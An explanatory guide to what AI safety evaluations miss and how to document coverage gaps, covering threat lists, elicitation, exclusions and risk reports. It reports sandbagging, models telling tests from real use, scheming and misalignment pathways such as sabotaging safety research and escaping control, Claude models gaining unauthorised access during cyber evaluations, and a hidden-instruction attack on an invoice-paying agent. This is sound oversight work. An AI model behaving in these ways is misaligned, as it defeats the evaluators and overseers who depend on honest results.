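# What a safety evaluation cannot detect, and how to document it

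## How a safety evaluation works and where its gaps arise

A safety evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, meant to help people judge whether an AI system could cause harm. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run safety evaluations on new models. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and what protections to put around it. No evaluation tests for every danger. A coverage gap is a danger that an evaluation did not test for, or could not have detected if it was present.

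### The usual workflow

Most evaluations of dangerous abilities follow a common pattern, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, drew from the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has four steps:

1. Identify threats. The evaluators write threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and with what access and resources.
2. Design proxy tasks. Nobody wants to test a model by having it carry out an attack, so the evaluators pick a safer or simpler task to stand in for the dangerous one.
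3. Try to make the model succeed. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra tools or further training.
4. Act on the result. If the model succeeds, the developer holds back the release or stops training until it has dealt with the risk.

An explainer from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the worry that a model could help a non-expert make a bioweapon. One outcome that would matter is the model supplying technically sound protocols for making dangerous agents. The things evaluators can measure are narrower still, such as a score on biology questions or the planning time a volunteer saves in a hypothetical scenario.

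If the model succeeds at the proxy tasks, the workflow prescribes an action. If the evaluators cannot get the model to do them, the developer is left to infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is therefore safe to deploy. Developers seldom spell this reasoning out. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even where the models' scores on dangerous tasks look strong.

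The inference also depends on whether the evaluators tested a capability, a propensity or a safeguard. A capability test checks whether a model can do something, such as finding a flaw in a program. A propensity test checks whether the model tends to do something when it has the chance, such as deceiving the person it works for. A safeguard test checks whether the protections hold under attack, for instance when testers try to talk a model out of its refusals (a form of red-teaming). The three are easy to confuse. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put harmful requests to a small open model in six languages and had to discard the copyright questions. The model recited English song lyrics on request but produced none in Yoruba. It could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics, but the result looked like a safeguard at work.

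Evaluation results appear in several kinds of document. A system card, which the developer publishes with a model's release, describes the model and its test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report assesses the overall danger from a developer's systems. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, rather than with each model, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The report must explain how the company chose its threat models, what evidence it has, what protections are in place and how much risk remains after them. Outsiders also write risk reports, such as the independent evaluator METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

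### What has to hold before a failed task means safety

Barnett and Thiergart find that concluding a model is safe because it failed the tasks rests on three assumptions. They think each is easier to defend for human misuse than for harm a model causes on its own.

The first assumption, comprehensive threat modelling, is that the evaluators have considered every route to harm. For misuse, they have to find every route that a malicious person could find. This is hard when that person works for a government, but experts in the field can at least attempt it. An autonomous model, however, may notice routes that no human would. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), gives the example of a language model that has also learned from genomic data and spots a biological threat that biologists have missed.

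A safety evaluation that uses proxy tasks also depends on their validity. Failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the proxy to do the dangerous task. If the model could do the dangerous task by another method, failing the proxy does not rule that out. Evaluators who know their subject as well as the attackers do can perhaps show that human attackers have no other method. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show this for an autonomous model, since it may work in ways that do not require the skills people would need.

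GPT-4 Turbo's results on CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 benchmark of software flaws, best illustrate the last assumption, adequate elicitation. The model first exploited 5% of the memory errors known as buffer overflows. Barnett and Thiergart recount that after a team at Project Naptime gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The 5% result had greatly understated the model's ability.

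For misuse, evaluators need only bring out as much ability as attackers could. They can also give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the freedom to train it further on dangerous tasks. Evaluators lose these advantages over attackers if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. For autonomous harm, there is no human attacker to compare against, so evaluators have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do. The model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Researchers have seen sandbagging in experiments, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so the assumption that evaluators have brought out enough of a model's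 ability is harder to defend than it was in 2024.

"Easier to defend" is a relative judgement. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 overlooked important threats or under-elicited the models, even for misuse. They conclude more generally that evaluations set a lower bound on ability and never an upper one. A success proves the ability is there, but a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that it is absent. That seems right about proof, though a failure can still be weaker evidence of absence, and its strength depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. They propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and halt development where the justification falls short.

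Predicting the abilities of future models requires more assumptions than testing current ones. Developers look for precursor abilities, lesser skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop when they find them. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this plan. Three of them (threat coverage, valid proxies and adequate elicitation) also apply to testing current models. The other four are that the dangerous ability requires the precursor, that enough extra computing power separates the two for a test to fall in between, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that they forecast accurately from it. Of these four, Barnett and Thiergart think only the tracking may be feasible, and it would depend on honest reporting by developers.

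### Five kinds of gap

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a compact formula for what evaluators leave open:

$$\mathcal{K}_{\text{uncharacterized}} = \mathcal{K}_{\text{relevant}} \setminus \mathcal{K}_{\text{assessed}}$$

The uncertainty left after a safety evaluation consists of the relevant capabilities that nobody has assessed. It doesn't prove that there is a hidden danger. This definition is a reasonable start, but nobody can list every relevant capability, and assessments vary so much that a weak test can miss a capability even when it is on the list.

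It helps to sort gaps by cause. Suppose an inspector tests the smoke alarm in a house and reports that the family is safe from fire and fumes.

- Nobody thought of the threat. The inspector's checklist predates electric scooters, and a burning scooter battery in the hall could block the only way out before the alarm does any good.
- The inspector excluded the threat. The report has a line stating that he did not check for carbon monoxide.
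- The test conditions differed from real use. He tested the alarm with the bedroom doors open, and the family sleeps with them shut.
- The danger was too small or rare to show. The alarm fails once in 500 tries, and he pressed the button three times.
- Someone withheld the evidence. He saw scorched wiring in the fuse box, and the seller had him leave it out of the report.

The alarm sounded every time he tested it, so his tests revealed none of the five gaps. The gaps need different remedies. For example, pressing the button another thousand times would probably expose the rare fault but would do nothing about the carbon monoxide.

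Each has a counterpart in the evaluation of computer systems. Gaikwad compares threats nobody thought of to the history of cryptography, where academics spent roughly two decades judging systems by their mathematics. When Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines in 1993, he found that almost all of it came from faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and abuse of human procedures, rather than from flaws in the mathematics.

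Exclusions are easier to spot when they are declared. In its first risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic said it focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Readers can dispute that choice because it was disclosed, which they can't do with a silent omission, a threat that was neither assessed nor mentioned.

An evaluation can miss a danger it was designed to look for if the test conditions differ from those of real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models.

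A few dozen runs will usually miss a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand runs. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current practice readily shows that a model can do something, but rarely gives rigorous statistical evidence that it cannot do so at rates that matter for policy.

Some gaps arise because evaluators saw evidence that they could not publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Readers therefore cannot check how that evidence supports the conclusions, although METR did list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Access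 to non-public evidence can also change an evaluator's conclusions. METR used a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and other non-public data to review the report's section on automated research. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Why a coverage gap is not measurement error

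Measurement error is imprecision in measuring what a test does cover, from sources such as a small sample, a careless grader or a noisy score. More runs and better grading reduce this error but don't close most coverage gaps.

Gaikwad's experiment shows both sampling uncertainty and a gap in coverage. In English the model gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful requests. The sample was small, so the true rate could have been several per cent. Testing a few thousand more English prompts would have narrowed that range, but it would have revealed nothing about Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba or Tagalog, where the same requests drew 35 unsafe replies out of 375. The non-English figures have measurement error of their own, since software translated the prompts and graded the replies, and no native speaker checked them. Gaikwad offers the result as an existence proof, and the difference is large enough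 to show that a valid English result may not hold in other languages.

Rare dangers are a borderline case of a coverage gap, because running more trials makes evaluators more likely to see them. They still count as one when the evaluators ran too few trials to have a fair chance of seeing them.

### From "we saw no failure" to "it cannot fail"

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading evaluations as a biochemist reads laboratory experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurements support. She points out that picking the capital of Laos from four options shows something different from naming it without options. Likewise, finding errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help someone fix a failed experiment.

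Suppose a model fails all 50 of its attempts at a set of laboratory troubleshooting tasks. People can draw much broader conclusions from this clean result, but each one needs evidence that the 50 attempts do not supply.

| Claim | Extra evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It failed these 50 attempts | None beyond the transcripts and the scoring rules |
| It would usually fail other tasks from the same set | A fair sample of the set, with enough tasks in it |
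| It cannot do tasks of this sort | Strong elicitation, and checks for sandbagging |
| It cannot do the dangerous work these tasks stand for | A reason why the dangerous work requires the tested skill |
| It cannot cause this harm in use | Tests with the tools, users, memory and safeguards of the real system |
| It cannot cause serious harm | A reason to think the list of threats is complete, and clean results for every threat on it |

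The lower claims can be useful, and an evaluation that supports only the first two may still be a good one. A problem arises when a document reports evidence for the second claim but states the fifth as its conclusion.

Google DeepMind, for example, argued in a safety case that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. Part of the evidence came from 11 tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-case written to press the objections. According to its analysis, nine of the 11 tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model notices that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. If so, the 11 results provide about as much evidence as three distinct tests would. The reviewers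 also object that each test covered a single session, so none could detect awareness that builds over many. Their most serious objection is that the argument is partly circular. A model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and the motive to fail such tests on purpose, so the argument assumes part of the inability it is meant to prove.

Better tests could answer much of that criticism. The last claim in the table is harder to test because it depends on who listed the threats and how, which more runs of the tests already on the list cannot settle.

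## Listing the ways harm could happen, and what the list misses

Threat enumeration means listing the ways a system could cause harm, so evaluators can decide what to test. Every later step depends on it, since evaluators can't design a proxy task for a threat they haven't listed.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting an evaluation with the decision it will inform. In the paper's example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned only with the next year, one jurisdiction, and developers who already work at the infrastructure. The evaluators then look for abilities that would make a critical difference to such a developer, such as moving from one computer to another inside the network, and set a threshold, such as code that spreads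 through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts.

These choices shorten the list. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the list can leave out nuclear scenarios. If the assumed attacker is an insider, it can also leave out skill at researching a target from outside, because an insider already knows the place. Leaving that skill out is sensible for this decision, but the results would be a poor guide to a decision about outside attackers. Gekker and colleagues accept that it is often not feasible to define every threat model beforehand, and suggest refining the list while developing the tests.

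### Methods for building a list

Engineers had methods for listing threats long before they had AI systems. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices, and an employee approves each payment before the agent sends it.

In an attack tree, a method that the security engineer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999, the analyst writes an attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into steps. To make the agent pay a fake invoice, a thief has to forge the invoice and get it past the approval stage. He could bribe the employee, or hide an instruction in the document that makes the agent treat it as already approved. To find the cost of the cheapest attack, the analyst prices each step and adds up the required ones, counting only the cheapest option where the thief has a choice. If the forgery costs $100, the bribe $5,000 and the hidden instruction $50, the cheapest attack costs $150. An analyst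 who forgot about hidden instructions would have put it at $5,100. Forgetting an alternative can make a system look harder to attack than it is, but never easier.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, starts from what the system should do. A team goes through the process and applies a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "as well as" and "other than", to each step. If the agent should pay a supplier the approved amount, "no" could mean a missed payment and "more" an overpayment. "As well as" could mean that the agent pays correctly but also emails the supplier's bank details to a stranger. The guide words prompt questions that the team might not have thought to ask, but only about steps in its own description of the process.

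In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then diagram how people, software and machines instruct each other. They ask whether harm would follow if an instruction were not given, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time, and then look for causes. STPA can find accidents in which every part works as designed. For example, an employee might approve every invoice because an AI agent has already screened them, while the agent pays whatever the employee approves. But if the diagram omits the agent's ability to edit supplier records, the analysts won't ask what happens when it edits them.

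Technique catalogues record methods that attackers have used. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps one called ATLAS for attacks on AI systems, based on real incidents and demonstrations by security researchers. The company would find hidden instructions and tampering with training data listed there. A catalogue saves each team from starting from scratch, but attackers can invent methods it doesn't yet include. ATLAS also mostly covers what people do to AI systems, so it is less useful for identifying harm that a model might cause on its own.

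The methods start from different places, so a team will probably find more by using two of them than by spending the same time on one.

### Matching threats to tests

Once evaluators have a list, they can set it against their tests in a matrix. The company with the invoice agent might draw up this one:

| Threat | Invoices with hidden instructions | 1,000 ordinary invoices | Quiz on fraud rules |
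|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction diverts a payment | Tested | | |
| The agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake | | Tested | |
| The agent sends bank details to an outsider | Partly tested | Partly tested | |
| The agent and the employee each assume the other has checked | | | |

The bottom row is empty, so the company has listed this threat without testing for it. The quiz column is also empty, so the quiz isn't relevant to any threat on the list. Real evaluations contain tests like the quiz. Gekker and colleagues point out that evaluators have measured AI models' cybersecurity abilities with challenges from CSAW, a public hacking competition. Some of those challenges test general computer science, such as finding a way through a maze.

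Only one test is relevant to diverted payments. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to use overlapping tests, because a capable model can fail a task by accident and a weaker one can pass by luck.

A cell can also be filled when much of what it covers is untested. Hidden instructions, for example, come in many forms, and the company may have tried only two of them. Software vulnerabilities pose the same problem on a larger scale. There are so many distinct ones that Gekker and colleagues call a suite containing all of them essentially impractical, and details as minor as coding style can change a model's success rate. They leave open how to verify that a suite has enough similar challenges that a model failing all of them probably can't find other vulnerabilities of that type.

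This makes the share of filled rows a poor measure of coverage. Three of the four rows above, or 75%, have some kind of test. If the company split hidden instructions into ten forms and its existing tests covered two of them, the same tests would fill four of 13 rows, or 31%.

The matrix doesn't help with a threat that has no row. Suppose thieves take over a real supplier's email account and send an invoice with new bank details. If nobody listed this threat, it leaves no blank cell, and the company could fill in the whole table and still have no test for it.

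In 2024, evaluators often lacked tests even for the threats they knew about. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) described a consensus among developers, outside evaluators, academics and government agencies that every area of risk had far fewer evaluations than it needed. The existing ones could only spot-check their area, covering a few scenarios each. Apollo builds evaluations itself and was calling for more funding for them. It also noted that the finding was its own reading of conversations, not the result of structured interviews. It expected the gap to widen without further effort, because evaluators have more to cover as models become more capable.

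Outsiders have gained much better access since then. METR ran its pilot assessment of AI agents inside four companies in early 2026. That October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. People with that access have a better chance of noticing a threat missing from the list, but these arrangements don't establish how much of the gap evaluators have closed. A developer has also now argued publicly that its list of threats is sufficient.

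### What a claim of completeness has to prove

An argument from a list of threats to the conclusion that overall risk is low needs at least five premises:

1. The evaluators defined the harm broadly enough to include what the decision-maker cares about.
2. Every route to that harm is either on the list or too unlikely or mild to matter.
3. The evidence shows that the risk from each listed route is low.
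4. The listed risks are still low when added together.
5. The system and its uses have not changed in relevant ways since the evaluators made the list.

Tests mostly provide evidence about the listed routes. Combining the risks is simple if each has a number. For example, if eight independent routes each have a 1% chance of leading to harm, the chance that at least one does is almost 8%. The premise about unlisted routes is the hardest to support, because nobody can test a route they haven't thought of.

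A catch-all category can support that premise by ensuring that no possibility falls outside the list, but adding one doesn't show how dangerous the possibilities in it are. For example, every house fire starts either in the kitchen or somewhere else. No expert is needed to confirm this, because it is true by logic alone, but "somewhere else" contains everything that nobody has examined.

An expert list of fire causes, such as cookers, heaters, wiring and candles, is more useful to an inspector because he can check each item, but logic doesn't guarantee that it is complete. It includes only the causes the experts thought of, and they may all have trained before scooter batteries were common.

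It is a mistake to treat an expert's list of causes as complete just because adding "other" makes it logically cover every case. "Cookers, heaters, wiring, candles and other" covers every fire, but an inspector who has checked the four named causes has not checked "other", and needs separate evidence that the risk from it is small. Records of past fires could provide that evidence. If investigators traced 98 of the last 100 fires in similar houses to the four named causes, the remaining risk is probably modest. New AI systems have no comparable record of accidents, so people who claim that the risk from "other" is small have to rely much more on judgement.

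### Eight pathways and everything else

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind about misalignment in high-stakes settings. The worry is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions and so make serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research, planting weaknesses that help later models, operating outside human control, and interfering with other AI companies or with governments.

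An earlier pilot report, on Claude Opus 4, used nine pathways. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) describes them as representative and says they came from a six-month analysis that drew on hundreds of people. Calling the list representative claims less than calling it complete, but it still implies that the listed pathways resemble the unlisted ones. That implication needs an argument, because the pathways people happened to think of are not a random sample.

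In the August report, Anthropic divides the total risk into three parts, which in symbols come to:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{covered}} + R_{\text{uncovered}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

Total risk is the catastrophic harm expected from misalignment in the assessed models with protections in place. It has three parts. Covered risk comes from unintended misalignment that causes harm through one of the eight pathways, while uncovered risk comes from unintended misalignment that causes harm through any other pathway. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system created on purpose.

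This division is logically exhaustive because someone either created the misalignment on purpose or didn't, and a pathway is either one of the eight or it isn't. Any risk that doesn't fit the other categories counts as uncovered risk.

Anthropic analyses covered risk in detail. It considers misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. Each contributes the product of three factors:

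$$R_{\text{covered}} = \sum_i p_i \, h_i \, u_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that this kind of misalignment exists, $h_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u_i$ is the fraction of that harm that protections would fail to stop. Anthropic mostly gives verbal ratings such as "low" and "very unlikely" instead of numbers. Much of the case depends on Anthropic's claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

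Nobody can fill in the three factors for uncovered risk, because nobody has named the pathways. The argument about uncovered risk therefore depends on Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic supports this claim by saying that it thought carefully about how misalignment could play out, that these eight pathways were what it could come up with, and that for each one it can argue either that the harm is unlikely or that staff would detect and stop it. The arguments about each pathway may be good, but they are evidence about covered risk. Only the careful thinking is relevant to whether the list is complete, so the support for Claim 7 is largely that Anthropic tried hard to find the pathways.

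Zvi Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7 for much the same reason in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on his blog thezvi. He finds the list useful and its pathways plausible, but doesn't accept that ruling them out rules out all others. In his view, Anthropic often argues that a threat is unlikely because its clearest form depends on a condition that probably doesn't hold. Less clear forms may not depend on that condition.

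He also compares the eight pathways to a held-out test set, which is data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training to test how a model handles new cases. If Anthropic designed its protections with these eight pathways in mind, then doing well against them is little evidence that the protections would work against a ninth. This is a strong objection, and Anthropic could address it by asking people who had not worked on the protections to propose new pathways, then checking how the existing protections would handle them.

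Mowshowitz also objects to what the total includes. Anthropic's definition of misalignment leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy work. Mowshowitz points to failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the harm he saw there was incidental, including accidental damage to the training process, but he still considers it misalignment in a high-stakes setting. If an AI system caused similar damage through an honest mistake, the total would exclude that harm entirely rather than count it as uncovered risk. A catch-all category covers only harms that fit the definition, so an argument that the list is complete needs a premise about how broadly the evaluators defined the harm.

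In Claim 8, Anthropic rates engineered risk as low. It argues that a capable backdoor would be hard to insert undetected, and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe this way. Mowshowitz replies that someone could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and get a far worse result than they wanted. He also points out that the total risk can't be smaller than any of its parts, so if engineered risk is low, the total can't be "very low". Anthropic did raise its rating of the total from "very low" to "low", but it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason and said its arguments probably still supported "very low". Without strict definitions of "low" and "very low", readers can't settle the disagreement.

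Anthropic deserves credit for writing the catch-all as a separate term, which lets readers see exactly which claim covers the unlisted pathways and judge it for themselves. The evidence for that claim is thin, though, and "unknown, probably low" would describe it better than "sufficient".

METR staff reviewed the misalignment section that October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. Reviewers who work only from a report can check whether its argument is coherent and suggest pathways from their own knowledge, but they can't search the company's records for pathways its staff overlooked.

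### Estimating how many threats are missing

If a second team draws up its own list without seeing the first, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many threats both teams have missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a third of the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used the same idea since the 1990s to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a program.

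Say one team finds 20 threats and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the threats there are, the total must be about 30. In general, if the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ threats with $m$ in common, the estimated total is:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together the teams found 25 different threats (20 + 15 − 10) out of an estimated 30, so they missed about five. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. With a standard correction for small samples, the 95% confidence interval for the total extends up to about 36, so the teams could have missed anywhere from none to about 11.

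That margin allows only for chance. The method also assumes that when one team finds a threat, the other team is no more likely to find it. This is rarely true of threat lists, so the estimate is usually too low.

One reason is that some threats are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 40 threats, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each obvious threat and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team finds 18 threats, and the lists have 13 in common. The formula gives 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so they would conclude that about two are missing. In fact 17 are missing, nearly all of them obscure. The lists overlap so much, even though neither team copied the other, because both teams found most of the obvious threats.

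Shared training makes this worse, because security specialists read the same papers and use the same catalogues. Suppose that in the example with 20 and 15 threats, six of the 10 threats in common came from a checklist that both teams had used. Those six are not evidence of how thoroughly the teams searched beyond the checklist. Without them, the lists have 14 and nine threats with four in common, which gives an estimate of 31.5. Adding the six back brings the total to 37.5, so the estimated number missing rises from five to about 12.

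The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on fraud and the other on data leaks, their lists will overlap very little even if both are thorough. If one team writes "hacking" and the other writes "stealing a password through a fake login page", someone has to decide whether they found the same threat. The more readily that person counts such entries as matches, the more complete the lists will look.

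When two teams have similar backgrounds, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. A large estimate means the list is clearly unfinished, but a small one is only weak reassurance, particularly about threats that neither team had the knowledge to find. The method also counts threats regardless of how severe they are, and one missing threat could be worse than the 25 on the list.

Evaluators can improve the estimate by choosing a second team with a different background and not showing it the first team's list until it has finished. They should also publish the overlap between the two lists. According to Mowshowitz, a METR staff member attacked the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its models internally and found several weaknesses that were new to the company, though none as severe as those it already knew about. Anthropic's list was therefore incomplete, but to estimate how incomplete,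 readers would also need to know how many of the known weaknesses the tester had found independently.

Searching records a second time can uncover security incidents, but it can also miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic used an automated search to pick out about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents by scanning them. The automated search missed a further set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It found the fourth incident in that set.

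Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. Because the scan found all four incidents known beforehand and no new ones, the formula gives a total of four, with none missing. That is encouraging, but the four were alike and so probably about equally easy to find. All of them happened in evaluations that one partner had built, after a misconfiguration left Claude connected to the open internet. The scan also began by looking for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that this step flagged. Claude would not have reviewed a serious incident that left no such signs.

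## Threats an evaluation says it does not cover

Evaluators also leave out threats they know about. An exclusion is a threat they say they did not assess, unlike a silent omission, which they don't mention.

It is easy to confuse an exclusion with an assumption or a limitation. Suppose the company with the invoice agent writes this in its report:

- "We did not test whether a phone call could persuade an employee to override the agent." This is an exclusion, because it names a threat that the company left out.
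- "We assumed that employees read every invoice before approving it." This is an assumption, something the authors take to be true without testing it.
- "We tried only 200 invoices with hidden instructions." This is a limitation, a weakness in the test of a threat that the company did cover.

The report has nothing about thieves who take over a supplier's email account, so that threat is a silent omission.

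If employees don't read the invoices, the company's results may be wrong even for the threats it tested. If the phone call works, those results usually still hold, but the company has another problem. Some assumptions also exclude threats. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for measuring how much a language model would help someone misuse it. The framework assumes an attacker with no laboratory, so it excludes every attacker who has one.

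A general admission that a list of threats is incomplete is not an exclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 lists eight pathways to harm and adds that the company doesn't believe "the space of such risks is deeply understood". This is candid, but it doesn't name any missing threat, so readers can't check whether anyone else has covered what the report leaves out.

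### Reasons for leaving a threat out

Evaluators exclude threats for at least five reasons, and a reader needs something different in each case. The examples come from the invoice company.

| Reason | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Theft of cash, because the agent only makes bank transfers | The fact that rules the threat out |
| Too hard to measure | Employees paying less attention after a year of accurate screening | The authors' best guess, or an admission that they have none |
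| Assessed in another document | Break-ins to the company's network, which a security audit covers | The audit's title, version and date |
| Too sensitive to discuss | Hidden instructions that still fool the agent | The names of independent people who have seen the evidence |
| Outside the budget | Invoices in Polish | The cost of the missing test |

Of these reasons for leaving out a threat, only irrelevance implies that the danger is small. A threat that is hard or expensive to test could be the worst one the system poses.

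When authors refer readers to another document, the version matters because documents change. METR (2026) reviewed a version of the Opus 4.6 report dated 11 February, then received another on 3 March and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version's content. A reference to "the Opus 4.6 report" could have meant either version.

When a report leaves out material because it is sensitive, its authors can still let some people check that material. Anthropic redacted parts of the Opus 4.6 report that it thought would help people misuse AI or reveal commercial secrets. It gave the redacted text to an internal team that stress-tests such reports, planned to share it with some external reviewers, and said it would ask all of them whether the redactions were appropriate. Other readers can then rely on the reviewers' opinion, though they can't judge the evidence for themselves.

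Companies seldom explain their exclusions well in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they manage severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated 12 frameworks on 65 criteria for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. One criterion was whether companies clearly justify and document the risks they exclude:

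| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 10% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA |
| 0% | Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |

The companies' median score for explaining why they left risks out is 10%, which on this scale means that a company barely acknowledges the issue. The same companies did better at covering the main risks in the research literature, with a median of 25%.

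To justify an exclusion, a company had to cite research, its own threat modelling or named outside experts. It earned extra credit for stating what would make it start monitoring the risk. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, such as whether it is plausible and severe, but don't explain why the excluded risks don't meet them.

Cohere did give a reason. It rejected radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of AI systems copying themselves, because it found the studies "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Stelling and colleagues object that Cohere doesn't indicate how it reached this decision or what would change it. The reason is also weak, because immature studies leave a risk uncertain, and it could just as easily be larger than they suggest as smaller.

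The scores are rough. A company could also meet the criterion by covering every main risk and breaking down loss of control into more specific risks. Google DeepMind appears to have done both, according to Stelling and colleagues' own description, so its score of 10% is hard to understand. SaferAI also disclosed that it helped write G42's framework. The ratings cover only the frameworks, so a company that explains its exclusions in a system card gets no credit. They also predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

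### Where a safety case records an exclusion

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Exclusions belong in the scope, which sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. The paper sketches a case that allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, and the developer must write a new case once that allowance runs out.

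An evaluation's objectives can also exclude threats, and these exclusions are harder to notice. The sketch defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more, so an accident that killed 900 people would not count, however likely it was.

Many safety engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram developed at the University of York in the 1990s. The claims, called goals, branch downwards until they reach evidence. Three kinds of note can sit beside them:

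- Context sets out what a claim is about, such as "invoices from existing suppliers, excluding those sent from hijacked email accounts".
- An assumption records something the authors haven't shown, such as "the bank phones suppliers before it accepts new account details".
- A justification explains why the authors argued as they did, such as "the bank has better records of account fraud than we do".

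Together, these notes record what the company excluded, who it thinks deals with the threat, and why it left the threat to them. GSN also has a small diamond to mark a claim not yet developed, which suits a threat the authors plan to assess later.

If the exclusion appears only beside a claim near the bottom of the diagram, the claim at the top may still be "the agent is safe to use". A manager who reads only the top would not learn that the evaluation excludes hijacked accounts. The authors should either repeat the exclusion at the top or narrow the claim there.

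### Finding doubts in a cyber safety case

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim in a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates defeaters using a cyber inability argument, which is an argument that a model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The example is a published template with hypothetical details added.

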